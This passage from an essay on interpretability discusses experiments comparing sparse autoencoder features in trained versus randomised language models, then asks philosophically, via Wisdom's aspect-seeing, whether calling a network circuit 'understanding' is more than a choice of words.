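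The models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random and had another language model write an explanation of each from texts that activated it. They then marked words in further texts, only some of which activated the feature, and asked the language model to use the explanation to tell which markings were correct. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and a perfect score is 1. The scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version in the largest model but were noticeably lower in the smallest.

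A control experiment suggests why. Heap and colleagues took a trained model and gave it new random numbers as input each time a word occurred, so that "bridge" never had the same code twice. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing. In the random models, each word kept the same code, so a feature could respond to "bridge" without any training, and "responds to the word *bridge*" would be an accurate explanation of it.

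The features did differ in how many words activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the features come from learning.

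In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. They fixed these parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest of the autoencoder on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
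| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one property without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are less damaging than they look. In the version that came closest to full training on the first two measures, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Such a direction can be written as

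0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction),

with the two parts at right angles. Its similarity to the learned part is 0.6. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training still had a lot of room to shape the features.

Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong features.

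The best reply on behalf of the proposal comes from Wisdom's story, in which the pair also studied gardens that nobody tended. Interpretability researchers can use random networks for the same kind of comparison. If a supposed sign of understanding is just as common in random networks, it should not persuade anyone. The bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet would probably not appear in a random network, which has no apparent way to connect an English name, a Greek sentence and a photograph. The evidence for the addition circuit is even stronger, because it does not depend on anyone's labels for features and a random network cannot do the sums.

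In the experiments, explanations of features in random models were often accurate about which words activated those features. An observer is likely to go wrong by reading "responds to the word *bridge*" as "has the concept of a bridge". That reading assumes a relation between the feature and other cases that does not exist. Someone who sees a circuit as understanding can therefore be wrong, just as someone who sees a likeness between two faces can be wrong to think the people are related.

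### Whether the proposal only renames a choice of words

A follower of Carnap could say that Omar has simply decided to apply "understanding" to circuits of this kind, and that talk of aspects describes only a feeling that came with the decision.

One of Wisdom's examples suggests an answer. As Trauma and Philosophy's *Some Wisdom from Wisdom* retells it, a woman is studying herself in a new hat when her friend says, "My dear, it's the Taj Mahal." She had felt all along that something about the hat was not quite right, and now she sees what it is. The comparison has changed how she sees the hat without changing her vocabulary.

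A person can also adopt a word without noticing the aspect. If a journal required authors to write "understands" whenever one mechanism produces all of a network's answers, Omar could follow the rule and still see the circuit only as a calculator. He would be like the aspect-blind man, who applies both "duck" and "rabbit" correctly. Noticing an aspect is therefore different from adopting a word, even if the first often leads to the second.

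The critic can accept this and still appeal to Chalmers's test. Ruth and Omar agree on all the ways the circuit resembles the girl or a calculator. They disagree only about which resemblances matter most, and the critic will say that this is also a choice.

The critic seems to be right on this point, since no fact about the network remains for them to discover. But Omar is doing more than stipulating a meaning, which would let him exclude the network by name without explanation. He has to give reasons, and a reason that counts against the network also counts against the girl unless he can show a difference between them. So Ruth's argument can change his mind even after the experiments are over.

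The change may not last. A week later, the same plot may again remind Omar of the inside of a calculator. Even then, he would have to explain how the girl differs from the network.
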